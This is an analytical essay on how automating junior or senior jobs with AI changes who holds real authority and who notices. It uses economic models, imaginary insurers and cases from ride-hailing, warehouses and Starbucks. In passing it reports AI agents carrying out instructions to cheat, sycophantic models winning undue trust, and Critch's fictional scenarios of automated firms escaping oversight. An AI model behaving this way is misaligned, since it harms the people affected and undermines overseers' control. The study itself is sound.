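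Overloading a manager has an advantage when the subordinates are human. An assistant who expects less supervision tries harder to find the answer, because the manager is less likely to discard his work. In the model, a firm therefore always benefits from giving its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can supervise well. Athey and colleagues note that software has no significant effort costs once developed. Reducing supervision therefore doesn't make its work more thorough, and the advantage disappears.

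Urgency matters because checking takes time. Aghion and Tirole imagine a manager who can begin to check only once the proposal arrives, and who loses some of its value for every hour she waits. If we ignore interest, she approves without looking whenever

*α/(1 − α) ≥ hT*

where T is how long the decision stays useful and h is the rate at which she would find the answer. Suppose the insurer sets a price that will hold for eight hours, and a manager needs about an hour to work out the best one. Then hT is 8. If α is 0.7, the left-hand side is 2.3 and she looks into it first. If α is 0.9, it is 9 and she signs at once. AI can shorten T as well, for instance if competitors' software changes prices every few minutes. But it can also relieve the pressure. If the deadline is fixed, a draft that arrives after a minute instead of a day leaves more time to check it.

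The effect of having several superiors is less certain. Two reviewers who share the benefit of a good decision may each leave the reading to the other. With the assistants, and with reading taking the same effort as before, each reviewer would work out only 23% of claims, and at least one would know the answer in 41%, compared with 60% for a single head. Adding a second reviewer can therefore reduce control, but it can also increase it if the reviewers want different things and each has a reason to check, or if one person's time runs out so quickly that a second reader adds a lot. A company that buys an AI tool may well divide responsibility for it between claims, IT and compliance, although AI itself doesn't create extra superiors.

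### Whose aims the software serves

A human subordinate's preferences differ from his manager's because he has interests of his own. Aghion and Tirole mention perks, experience, the chance to show ability and the wish to avoid unpleasant work. Software has no career at the insurer, so one might expect its congruence with the manager to be close to 1.

But somebody has to tell the software what to aim for, and Athey and colleagues list putting a firm's objectives into digital form as one of the difficulties. Software that the supplier trained on old payments may reproduce the assistants' habits. If the supplier sold it on the promise of lower payouts, it may reject doubtful claims that an informed head would have paid. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that power struggles continue in organisations that use AI agents, and that the leverage moves to whoever controls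 an agent's objective and permissions. He proposes a way to audit who that is but has not yet tested it. According to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), suppliers may also keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge, while the human operators take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures.

The subordinate's share of decisions is 85.5% in the model, but some of that share may belong to people, such as a finance director who asked for a stricter setting. An investigator should ask who chose the objective, who can change the settings, and whether the head would hear about a change.

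Training can also give a system tendencies that make people trust it too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI models took the user's side more often than human judges did, and users trusted them more for it. In the model's terms, this would raise the head's estimate of α while α itself stayed the same or fell.

A single figure for α is also less informative about software than about a dozen people. Assistants have different habits, so a claimant who gets a bad one today may get a better one next time, whereas the software applies one configuration to every file. If nine claims in ten are for burst pipes and the tenth is for subsidence, software that gets every burst pipe right and every subsidence claim wrong has an α of 0.9. The supplier can also change α for all claims at once with an update, which nobody could do with the assistants.

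### Approval as sensible delegation

A good objection is that none of this is a loss of control. A manager who approves proposals from a better-informed source is doing her job, and large organisations could hardly work otherwise. In the 1980s, General Electric's head office ran its long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and paid them little attention. It concentrated on aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole cite this as a reasonable way to divide attention. It would be strange to say that the executives had lost control of the long-established businesses.

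Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority within a firm stays at the top. She can delegate only informally, by promising not to interfere and keeping her word because both sides want the arrangement to last. Orzach and Quist (2024) add in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* that she can also do this by keeping the right to decide, making little effort to inform herself, and approving what she is given. Either way, she can take the decision back. This should be easier with software than with a person, since there is no promise to break and nobody to demoralise.

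People who program with AI seem to delegate selectively. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. They may be concentrating on the decisions that matter most, but a rejection rate can't show how carefully they read the requests they approved. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share grows with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

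In the model, whoever knows the options decides and so has real authority. For most claims that is no longer the head, and the objection does not change this. It can show that the company has no reason to mind, but that depends on whether the head could take the decisions back if she needed to, which she can do only while she can still become informed again.

Suppose, in the example, that a software update reduces α from 0.9 to 0.3. Not counting effort, a head who can go back to working out 60% of the claims herself still gets a payoff of 0.71, while a head who is stuck at 10% gets 0.36. When α was 0.9, the two might have looked exactly alike, because both read one file in ten and signed the rest, even though only the first could undo her delegation.

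To go back, the head must first notice that something has changed. If she works out ten claims in a hundred and α falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the number of wrong recommendations she can recognise rises from about one to about three, which could easily be chance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continually as evidence about the system comes in. This would improve on a fixed arrangement, but the evidence has to come from somebody who can recognise a bad recommendation without the software's help.

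She must then be able to judge the files, and there are signs that this ability weakens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users who take fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy, and experienced developers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Better displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents an interface that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* also notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

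Still, people do sometimes take decisions back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back to their earlier habits, presumably because they still knew how to decide without it. Orzach and Quist's model gives a manager more reason to stay involved than Aghion and Tirole's does, because she puts her effort into examining the subordinate's idea instead of searching for a rival one, so better proposals don't make that effort pointless. They give the example of Steve Jobs, who once asked for fifty versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. A claims head who examines the software's draft in this way could also stay informed about the claims that matter.

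Direct evidence on how AI shifts authority at work is thin. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) systematically reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 on how firms allocate decision authority. The cost of taking decisions back may be easier to establish for a particular company. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost. She will reverse it only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. If reopening a claim costs the insurer £300, errors below £300 will stand. To take back the whole class of claims, the insurer would have to hire people and teach them to read the files, and once the assistants have been gone for a few years, there may be nobody left to teach them.

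## Whether the order of automation changes who is in control or who notices

Suppose the insurer had replaced its head of claims before any of the assistants. It might have handed just as many decisions to software, but twelve people would have known about it. The order of automation can change how much real authority people lose and how soon, and it can also change who notices. The claim that automating junior jobs first hides the loss of control depends mainly on who notices, and it could be true even if both orders ended with software deciding everything.

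Nobody seems to have compared similar firms that automated in opposite orders. The available evidence consists of economic models, experiments on particular mechanisms, and fictional histories.

### Workers for routine cases, experts for exceptions

Most of the models build on a theory of hierarchy that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. In this theory, workers handle the cases they can solve and pass the rest to an expert, who spends her time on exceptions. In 1924, Alfred Sloan described his work as head of General Motors in much the same way.

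The theory has a simple version. Cases vary in difficulty, and a worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of them. Each question to the expert takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a case, whether or not she knows the answer. One expert can then support

*n = 1 / (h(1 − z))*

workers. If the claims assistants can settle 75% of claims alone, and a question costs the head a third of the time an assistant spends on a claim, she can support twelve of them. If they could settle 90%, she could support thirty.

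The head of such a department never sees three quarters of the claims, and her assistants decide which ones count as exceptions. When software replaces the assistants, it makes that decision too, so what she knows about her own department then depends on what the software passes up to her.

### Where firms would put AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms that can use AI in either layer of Garicano's hierarchy. A bottom-automated firm has AI workers and a human expert, while a top-automated firm has human workers who take difficult cases to an AI. No firm uses AI in both layers, because the AI expert couldn't solve any case that the AI workers couldn't.

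How firms use AI depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as a former worker ("basic" AI), firms necessarily use it as a worker, and some people move from routine work to problem solving. If it knows as much as a former expert ("advanced" AI), firms necessarily use it as an expert and may also use it as a worker, and some former experts move to routine work. As AI improves, one would therefore expect firms to automate routine work first and problem solving later. But even with advanced AI, some of the most knowledgeable people supervise AI workers.

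Ide and Talamàs also look at AI that can only advise, for technical or regulatory reasons. It can't do the routine work, so firms use it only in the expert's role. So under a rule that software may advise but never decide, the assistants would keep formal authority over every claim, but they would ask the software about the claims they were least able to judge.

The AI in these firms can identify the cases it can't solve. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, which only someone with the relevant knowledge can spot. When AI automates the junior layer, the firm in this model hires fewer but more skilled juniors, who check the AI's output and pass fewer cases to the experts. When AI automates the expert layer, the firm can hire juniors who know less. In both cases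 the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises as the AI improves, so a firm may need its experts as much as ever in the early years and fewer of them later.

One of their examples of AI in the expert layer is Lilli, a system at the consulting firm McKinsey that answers questions junior staff might otherwise have asked a senior colleague. A firm can introduce a tool like this without cutting any jobs. Software would then provide some of the guidance that senior staff used to give, but the organisation chart would show no automation.

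The prediction in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that middle managers go first holds only under a particular condition. The likelihood of replacement at each level is the saving, which rises towards the top, multiplied by the feasibility, which falls. Suppose a firm has four levels, each costing 30% more than the one below, and the saving is in proportion to the cost. The feasibility figures here are invented:

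| Level | Saving | Feasibility, case A | Likelihood, case A | Feasibility, case B | Likelihood, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 2.20 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Upper manager | 1.69 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Lower manager | 1.30 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Line worker | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

In case A, upper managers are replaced first, because automation stays highly feasible up to the level just below the executives. In case B, feasibility falls steadily with seniority, and line workers are replaced first. Executives are replaced last in both cases, so the people who sign the decisions remain after the people below them have been replaced.

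Some firms do seem to be losing managers. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites Ewens and Giroud's study of more than 3,100 US public companies, which found that companies reduced their management layers after adopting AI. It also cites a study by Babina and colleagues, which found proportionally fewer middle and senior employees at firms that invested in AI.

In Farach's own model, this flattening has a limit, because AI reduces the time a manager spends on routine coordination but some consequential decisions still need a person. If a manager can supervise twelve people and spends a fifth of her time with each on such decisions, AI can raise the number to sixty at most. A firm that gave her two hundred would be leaving some of those decisions to someone or something else. Farach assumes the size of this limit and doesn't measure it, but a board could estimate it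 for its own managers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts an "AI sandwich". Human directors at the top set the aims, AI agents in the middle do the work, and human experts at the bottom look for hidden errors and take on liability. The experts' position isn't secure, because their checks produce data that firms can use to automate the checking.

All these models are about output, wages, costs and the structure of firms, so any conclusion about control goes beyond them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a human expert always knows at least as much as the AI workers she supervises, while human workers who consult an AI never know more than it does. This supports the conclusion that automation from the bottom keeps people in control and automation from the top takes control away only if two of the model's assumptions hold. The first is that everyone's knowledge stays fixed, so a head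 who has signed drafts for five years is as good a judge of claims as on her first day. The second is that AI passes up every case it can't solve. Without these assumptions, the human at the top may or may not have an expert's knowledge.

### Fewer independent reports

Bottom-up automation could weaken control itself in at least three ways. First, the head loses twelve people who each saw part of the business firsthand. Their mistakes were partly independent, so one assistant's odd recommendation stood out against the others.

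A standard formula in statistics shows how much this independence is worth. If n reports are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

fully independent reports. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasts. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, twelve assistants are worth about 3.8 independent reports. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, so a head who asks a second and a third AI system for its opinion learns little from their agreement.

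These were forecasting questions and the models are old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. The head could still get better recommendations on average from the software than from the assistants, but would have fewer signs of which ones to doubt.

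Assistants also learn things that never reach a file, for example from a claimant's voice on the telephone. *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (Dunham, 2026) describes a paper in which Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers stop gathering first-hand knowledge when they ask an AI about a problem instead of the people involved. They expect this mostly under time pressure. Managers who know they will have to answer for a decision may think it through more carefully, so a head with no assistants won't necessarily become ignorant, though she has fewer people to ask.

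If the company replaced its managers first, the assistants would still see the claims and talk to the claimants. Their reports would go to software that might not act on them, but a director could still ask the assistants what was happening.

### Nobody to refuse

Software may also be less likely to refuse an unfair instruction than the assistants it replaces. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, instructed human and AI agents to cheat and found that the AI agents were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the AI agents' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

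People also asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80% cheated when they could set the machine a goal. At the insurer, a director might tell the software to reduce payouts on doubtful claims without having to say how. With assistants, she would probably have had to explain the policy to twelve people, any of whom could have asked an embarrassing question.

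The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have long since overtaken. Developers can also train a model to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, interprets it to mean that Claude should refuse, as a soldier or an employee might, to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

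A model trained this way might object more reliably than a frightened employee. But the developer decides what it refuses, and the same training applies in every firm that uses the model. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) reviews research on AI agents that can reject a goal, and also mentions a concern that a fully digital environment might leave neither people nor AI agents able to disobey. For example, an assistant's objection would have little effect if the payment system accepted only the software's figure.

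Staff who remain under an AI manager may not be able to refuse to work with it either. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI "clones" of managers, both managers and workers expected that anyone who openly refused to work with the clones would lose their place to someone more compliant. They were speculating about the future, and one participant thought the outcome would depend on who had negotiating power. Automating from the top therefore keeps the people who could object, but they may not be able to do so safely.

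### Reviewers nobody has trained

The third loss takes longer. Today's head of claims probably learned to judge difficult files while working as an assistant. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* leaves open how firms will develop experienced people if AI does the work that used to train them.

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how automating novices' work can reduce the expertise passed on to them. In the model, novices learn by working beside an expert and give their labour in exchange, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they might acquire. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the displaced novices work with weaker experts and learn less. Output rises at once, but growth can slow later, when those novices become experts and teach the next generation.

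In this model, the damage can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, so a board that only counted its trainees would miss it. The board would have to ask who was teaching them and what work they did together.

Automation can also help knowledge spread faster if it cuts the time an expert needs to supervise each piece of work, because she can then take on more work and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but he describes it as preliminary, and it doesn't yet show where the displaced novices went.

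*The Capability Transfer* (2026) offers a way to estimate how long the shortage takes to appear. Its "pipeline index" compares how much unaided practice juniors get on work that AI can't do reliably with how much they got before AI. The index is 1 at the start and 0 if juniors hand everything to the software. Leaving out layoffs, the number of senior people changes each year according to

*next year's seniors = (1 − r) × this year's seniors + r × original seniors × pipeline index*

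where r is the share who retire each year. Suppose an insurer has 20 people who can judge a difficult claim unaided, 5% of them retire each year, and the index falls to 0.4. In the long run the insurer will have only 8. After five years, however, it still has about 17, and after ten years about 15.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) also argues that apparent stability in high-stakes fields may hide the loss of people able to check the work. As these people become scarcer, each check costs more. In *The Capability Transfer*'s model, a firm can train new seniors only by having juniors do some of the difficult work without AI and accepting that they will do it less well at first.

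Replacing the managers first would also disrupt training, so training is a weaker argument for the importance of order than it looks. The assistants would still settle burst-pipe claims, but they would have no experienced manager to teach them about subsidence. They might learn from the software, but someone who learned everything from it would struggle to notice its mistakes. The main difference is that automating junior jobs first leaves the experts in post until they retire, so the firm looks well supplied with experts for years.

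### Why the order might not matter

The best-known argument that order makes no difference comes from Critch (2021), whose *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the same fictional story twice. In the "management first" version, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind. One company then develops a version that can do engineering, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly everyone.

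In "engineering first", the software begins by writing code, and a later version takes over the managers' decisions. Everything after that is the same in both scenarios. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, regulators can't follow what they are doing, board members no longer know whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content, and in the end humans go extinct.

Critch argues that competition rewards firms for automating whatever they can, and that the order in which jobs are automated doesn't change the result. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who still arrive even if they change places on the way or one of them wanders off and comes back.

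Another pair of his stories is about human approval. In one, two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people in each country watch the system's output and decide whether to retaliate, but the malfunction misinforms them and they start the same war. They have formal authority, but everything they know comes from the system they are supposed to check. A claims head who has no assistants and reads only the software's summaries is in the same position.

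The stories illustrate an argument but aren't evidence for it. They also don't directly compare juniors with executives, because the two versions differ by type of work and the engineering software replaces both junior and senior engineers. One admiring reader objected that the essay assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object. Another reader thought the essay distracts from the larger danger of AI systems with aims of their own.

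For a board or regulator, the more important limitation is that the two orders of automation lead to the same outcome only if nobody intervenes. People can intervene only if they notice they are losing control, so the order could still affect the outcome by changing whether they notice. Critch partly answers this with a third version of the scenario, in which noticing isn't enough because acting on it is too expensive. Governments notice and demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, and the stricter ones give in or decline.

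That is a serious problem for a whole economy, but a single insurer can usually keep a few people reading claims without going out of business. Critch's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about where unchecked competition leads. It doesn't show that the order of automation has no effect on what people could notice along the way, or on whether one firm could stop.

### Two insurers with opposite orders

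Two more imaginary insurers, Alder and Birch, illustrate the difference. Each starts with a head of claims, two team leaders and twelve assistants, and a regulator requires each insurer to name one person who is accountable for claims. Each ends with software that settles every claim and one named person who signs for them. Alder automates its junior jobs first, and Birch its senior jobs.

| Step | Employees can see | The board can see | The regulator can see |
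|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1: software drafts routine claims, and departing assistants have no successors | Which drafts are wrong, and that colleagues are leaving | Lower costs, with the same head in charge | The same named person |
| Alder 2: the last assistants and team leaders leave; the head reads only difficult claims | Only the head sees the drafts | A much smaller department, with the same head | The same named person |
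| Alder 3: the head signs every claim unread | Only the head knows | No change | No change |
| Birch 1: software decides difficult claims and directs the assistants; the head and team leaders leave | Twelve people now take instructions from software | The head who reported to it has gone | The firm has to name someone else, and picks its finance director |
| Birch 2: software takes over routine claims too, and the assistants leave one by one | Those who remain watch the work go | A much smaller department | The same finance director |
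| Birch 3: the last assistant leaves, and the finance director signs every claim unread | Only the finance director knows | Little change | No change |

The order of automation affects when people lose control of each kind of decision. At Birch, the software takes over difficult claims in the first step, while assistants still settle the routine ones. At Alder, it takes over most routine claims in the second step and difficult ones only in the third. If the difficult claims involve the most money, Birch gives up more control sooner. By this measure, bottom-up automation is safer because people keep making the most important decisions for longer.

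However, the transfer of authority is easier to notice at Birch than at Alder. Birch's largest transfer happens while twelve employees are there to see it, and the firm must tell the regulator about a change of name. Alder's last transfer happens when the head, by then alone in the department, stops reading. No post disappears that month, and because the head is the only witness, she would have to report herself.

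The chance that someone speaks up can depend heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 5% chance each year of telling the board or the regulator. With twelve people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, compared with 5% for one person. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, since they may all fear for their jobs or all assume that somebody else has spoken. An assistant might also see the instructions arrive without knowing that no manager had approved them.

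The comparison is partly unfair to Alder, because Birch abolished its managers' posts while Alder kept its head in post. Birch could have kept all three managers and let them pass on the software's answers as their own. The board and the regulator would then have seen no change, as at Alder. The assistants might still have noticed, for instance if a manager who used to take two days to answer difficult questions began answering them within a minute.

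Automating junior jobs first hides the loss of human control from outsiders, because the person who signs off is still there, and from insiders, because the people who worked for that person are gone. A firm that automated from the top but kept its managers' titles would hide the loss only from outsiders, at least until its junior staff had gone too.

An outsider can't tell from either order who controls the software's objective and permissions, which Shariff identifies as the source of leverage. At both insurers, that person could be a supplier's engineer whose name appears on no claim. The board could ask who it is at any step, though it may struggle to use the answer. Discussing governments, Kulveit and colleagues warn that oversight boards could remain in place without being able to control complex AI systems, and that reviewing those systems might require more AI.

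The order also affects what each insurer would need if it decided to return to human staff. After the second step, Alder still has a head who can judge difficult claims, but it would have to hire and train a dozen assistants before she could stop relying on the software for the rest. After the first step, Birch still has its dozen assistants and would need only a head, though people who can do that job are rarer. Once both firms have finished automating, each would need a head and assistants, and its board may not know that it needs either.

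## What happened to managers' and workers' choices where software directs work

Birch is imaginary, but some real companies have taken a similar first step, in which software directs the staff and their managers leave. Ride-hailing firms use software instead of dispatchers, and some warehouses and shops use it to set the pace of work or the next week's shifts. Much of this software is simpler than today's AI and applies rules that a manager or engineer chose.

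### What the software takes over

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on how employers use algorithms to control workers. They began with a division that Richard Edwards made in 1979. An employer directs people by specifying what they should do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. It evaluates them by reviewing their work, and disciplines them through punishments and rewards. For each of these, Kellogg and colleagues found two ways of using algorithms:

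| Part of control | Function | Choice a supervisor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting what workers can see or do | How much to leave to the worker |
| Direction | Recommending a task or an option | What the worker should do next |
| Evaluation | Recording what workers do | What to watch, and when |
| Evaluation | Rating them | Who is doing well |
| Discipline | Replacing them | Whom to dismiss |
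| Discipline | Rewarding them | Who gets more pay or better work |

Employers controlled work through machines and rules long before they used software to direct it. An assembly line set the pace without a foreman, and a rulebook fixed the penalty for lateness. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can be more comprehensive, faster, more interactive and more opaque than either. A foreman could see that the line was too fast and tell his own manager, but a supervisor who receives a worker's score from software may not know what went into it, and so has little basis for challenging it.

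The review focuses on conflict between employers and workers because Kellogg and colleagues thought economists and management scholars had written mostly about efficiency. It describes what employers can do with algorithms but doesn't measure how many do it.

### What managers in six countries report

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on the OECD employer survey mentioned earlier. In 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 staff in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and asked which of fifteen kinds of tool their firms provided.

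In the United States, 90% of managers reported at least one tool, compared with 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. European firms used software mostly to instruct workers (69%) and monitor them (67%), and less often to evaluate them (35%). Tools tended to be rarer when the consequences for the worker were more serious. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software for rewarding good performance and 14% had software for penalizing poor performance.

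These rates are high partly because the OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data about workers, so an electronic time clock could count. The 90% figure therefore does not measure the share of American firms in which software makes decisions.

About 60% of the managers thought the tools had improved the quality of their own decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Some of that autonomy may have come from more junior managers, since a regional manager who can see every shop's sales by the hour no longer has to ask the shop managers. She may also be approving good recommendations quickly and counting them as her own decisions. The head of claims in the earlier example was also better off with good software, although she decided far fewer claims.

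Managers were less happy with the tools' effects on workers and accountability. Nearly two thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each). A manager who can't follow the software's logic lacks some of the knowledge she needs to overrule it. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but the OECD calls for more research on whether these work. Its brief doesn't report how often managers departed from the software's recommendations, which would be better evidence of their authority than their opinion of the software's quality.

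Workers have a different view of the same tools. FEPS's *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024), from a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, brings together studies of transport, retail, warehousing, finance and journalism in Finland, Sweden and Norway. It concludes that the software can support workers, but often reduces their autonomy, adds pressure and makes decisions harder to understand. FEPS also reports that in a related Finnish survey, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about the software or felt they could influence decisions about its use.

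CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), from a confederation of managers' associations, cites a survey in which 75% of participating workers reported constant time tracking. But an employer can record everything and still let a human supervisor decide what to do about it.

### Ride-hailing

At an old-fashioned minicab firm, a dispatcher chose which driver got which customer, and the owner decided which drivers to drop. Uber and Lyft gave most of the dispatcher's work to software. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. The software offered each ride to a driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. The companies tracked how many rides each driver accepted and how passengers rated him, and they could remove drivers whose acceptance rate or rating fell too low.

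The drivers had the formal right to refuse a ride, but they could lose their work if they refused often. They also had nobody, such as a dispatcher, to persuade. Many used online forums to work out together how the system behaved.

More recently, the software has also begun deciding how to divide each fare. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers could easily check a fixed commission, but they can't predict a share that changes with every trip. No manager at Uber sets the share for each trip either.

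On paper, Uber is responsible for all this, and drivers decide when to work. Uber staff review some dismissals, but an Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that their role in several cases was little more than symbolic.

### Warehouses

Warehouses usually keep their supervisors, so they are a better place to examine whether supervisors can override the software. In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described the company's productivity system at a Baltimore warehouse, which tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in a little over a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system and denied dismissing people automatically.

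Thus a rule, rather than the supervisor, determined who was warned, unless she stepped in. The power to step in can be real, but a supervisor who has to justify each exception, when applying the rule needs no justification, will probably make few exceptions. We can't tell from the right to override alone how often supervisors at Baltimore used it, or whether anyone refused them.

Jiankun Sun and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too fiddly to follow, so they used a larger box. On average, the departures slowed packing.

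Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and to suggest a larger one from the start. In a randomised experiment, this reduced the rate of switching for those packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and the packing time by 4.5%. The packers had influenced the instructions by overriding them. Their override rate then fell because the software's suggestions were closer to what they wanted, not because they had less freedom or were less attentive. In the model of the claims department, this is higher congruence.

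Swedish warehouse workers under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy, less trust and a heavier workload, according to FEPS. Warehouses that control their staff closely may differ in other ways, so the software may not be the only cause.

### Shift schedules

A shop manager who draws up the rota decides which parents have Saturday off with their children, and she usually knows whose childcare has fallen through. In 2014 Jodi Kantor of *The New York Times* reported that scheduling software at Starbucks had contributed to a San Diego barista's constantly changing hours. Within days, the company promised more predictable schedules and said it would revise the software to give managers more input. A year later Noam Scheiber reported in the same newspaper that many baristas still had unpredictable hours.

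The shop manager remained responsible for staffing her shop throughout, although software had taken over some of her choices and head office set the limits on labour costs. Starbucks could offer to give some of those choices back because its shops still had managers who knew the staff. It would not have made the offer without a newspaper story, which depended on a barista who was willing to talk.

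### Supervision went before frontline work

In all these cases software took over part of the supervision while the drivers, packers and baristas stayed. This fits poorly with the claim that automating junior jobs first hides the loss of human control. Supervisors did lose real authority, which is consistent with the claim, but no junior jobs had been automated first.

Outsiders could see software's role more easily in some of these cases than in others. An Amazon supervisor and a Starbucks shop manager kept their posts, so an organisation chart would not have shown the change. Ride-hailing companies never had dispatchers for most of their drivers, and it is widely known that an app sends the car.

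The workers noticed in either case. Kellogg and colleagues call their resistance "algoactivism", and it ranges from individual tricks to organising on platforms, arguing about the system in public and going to court. This fits the comparison between Alder and Birch, but it may also distort the evidence. Researchers know a lot about algorithms in ride-hailing partly because there are so many drivers to interview. In a department whose junior staff have all gone, only the manager is left to interview, and she may not want to say that she signs everything unread. So the lack of well-documented cases of that kind doesn't show that they are rare.

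Many of the choices that dispatchers and shop managers lost went to other people. Uber's staff chose dynamic pricing, and Starbucks's head office chose the scheduling system and could announce changes to it. Software has no discretion when it applies a rule that cuts off every driver rated below a fixed number, but when it sets a different price for every trip, it makes choices that nobody made beforehand. A works council that says "the algorithm decides" in both cases will have trouble finding the right person to negotiate with.

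### A company that removed its managers

United Nations University described Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, as replacing its management chain with an AI system. In February 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Torniai's *Intelligence Over Hierarchy* reports that Dorsey and Roelof Botha, of the investment firm Sequoia, published an essay in March arguing that AI could take over a job for which companies had needed a hierarchy, routing information.

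The company kept two or three layers of management and said that it eventually wanted none. United Nations University describes a new structure in which some people build things, others coach, and a third group, the "directly responsible individuals", assemble teams and answer personally for what customers experience. The middle manager's choices were supposed to move, including what to report upwards, which problems to raise and which teams' work to compare. These choices determine what the chief executive sees. A directly responsible individual can also take every step that the system suggests and still be accountable for the result.

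Most of the news since then comes from Block's own executives. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that in July the company released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents join as members and that logs each agent's actions under that agent's identity. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could do the same.

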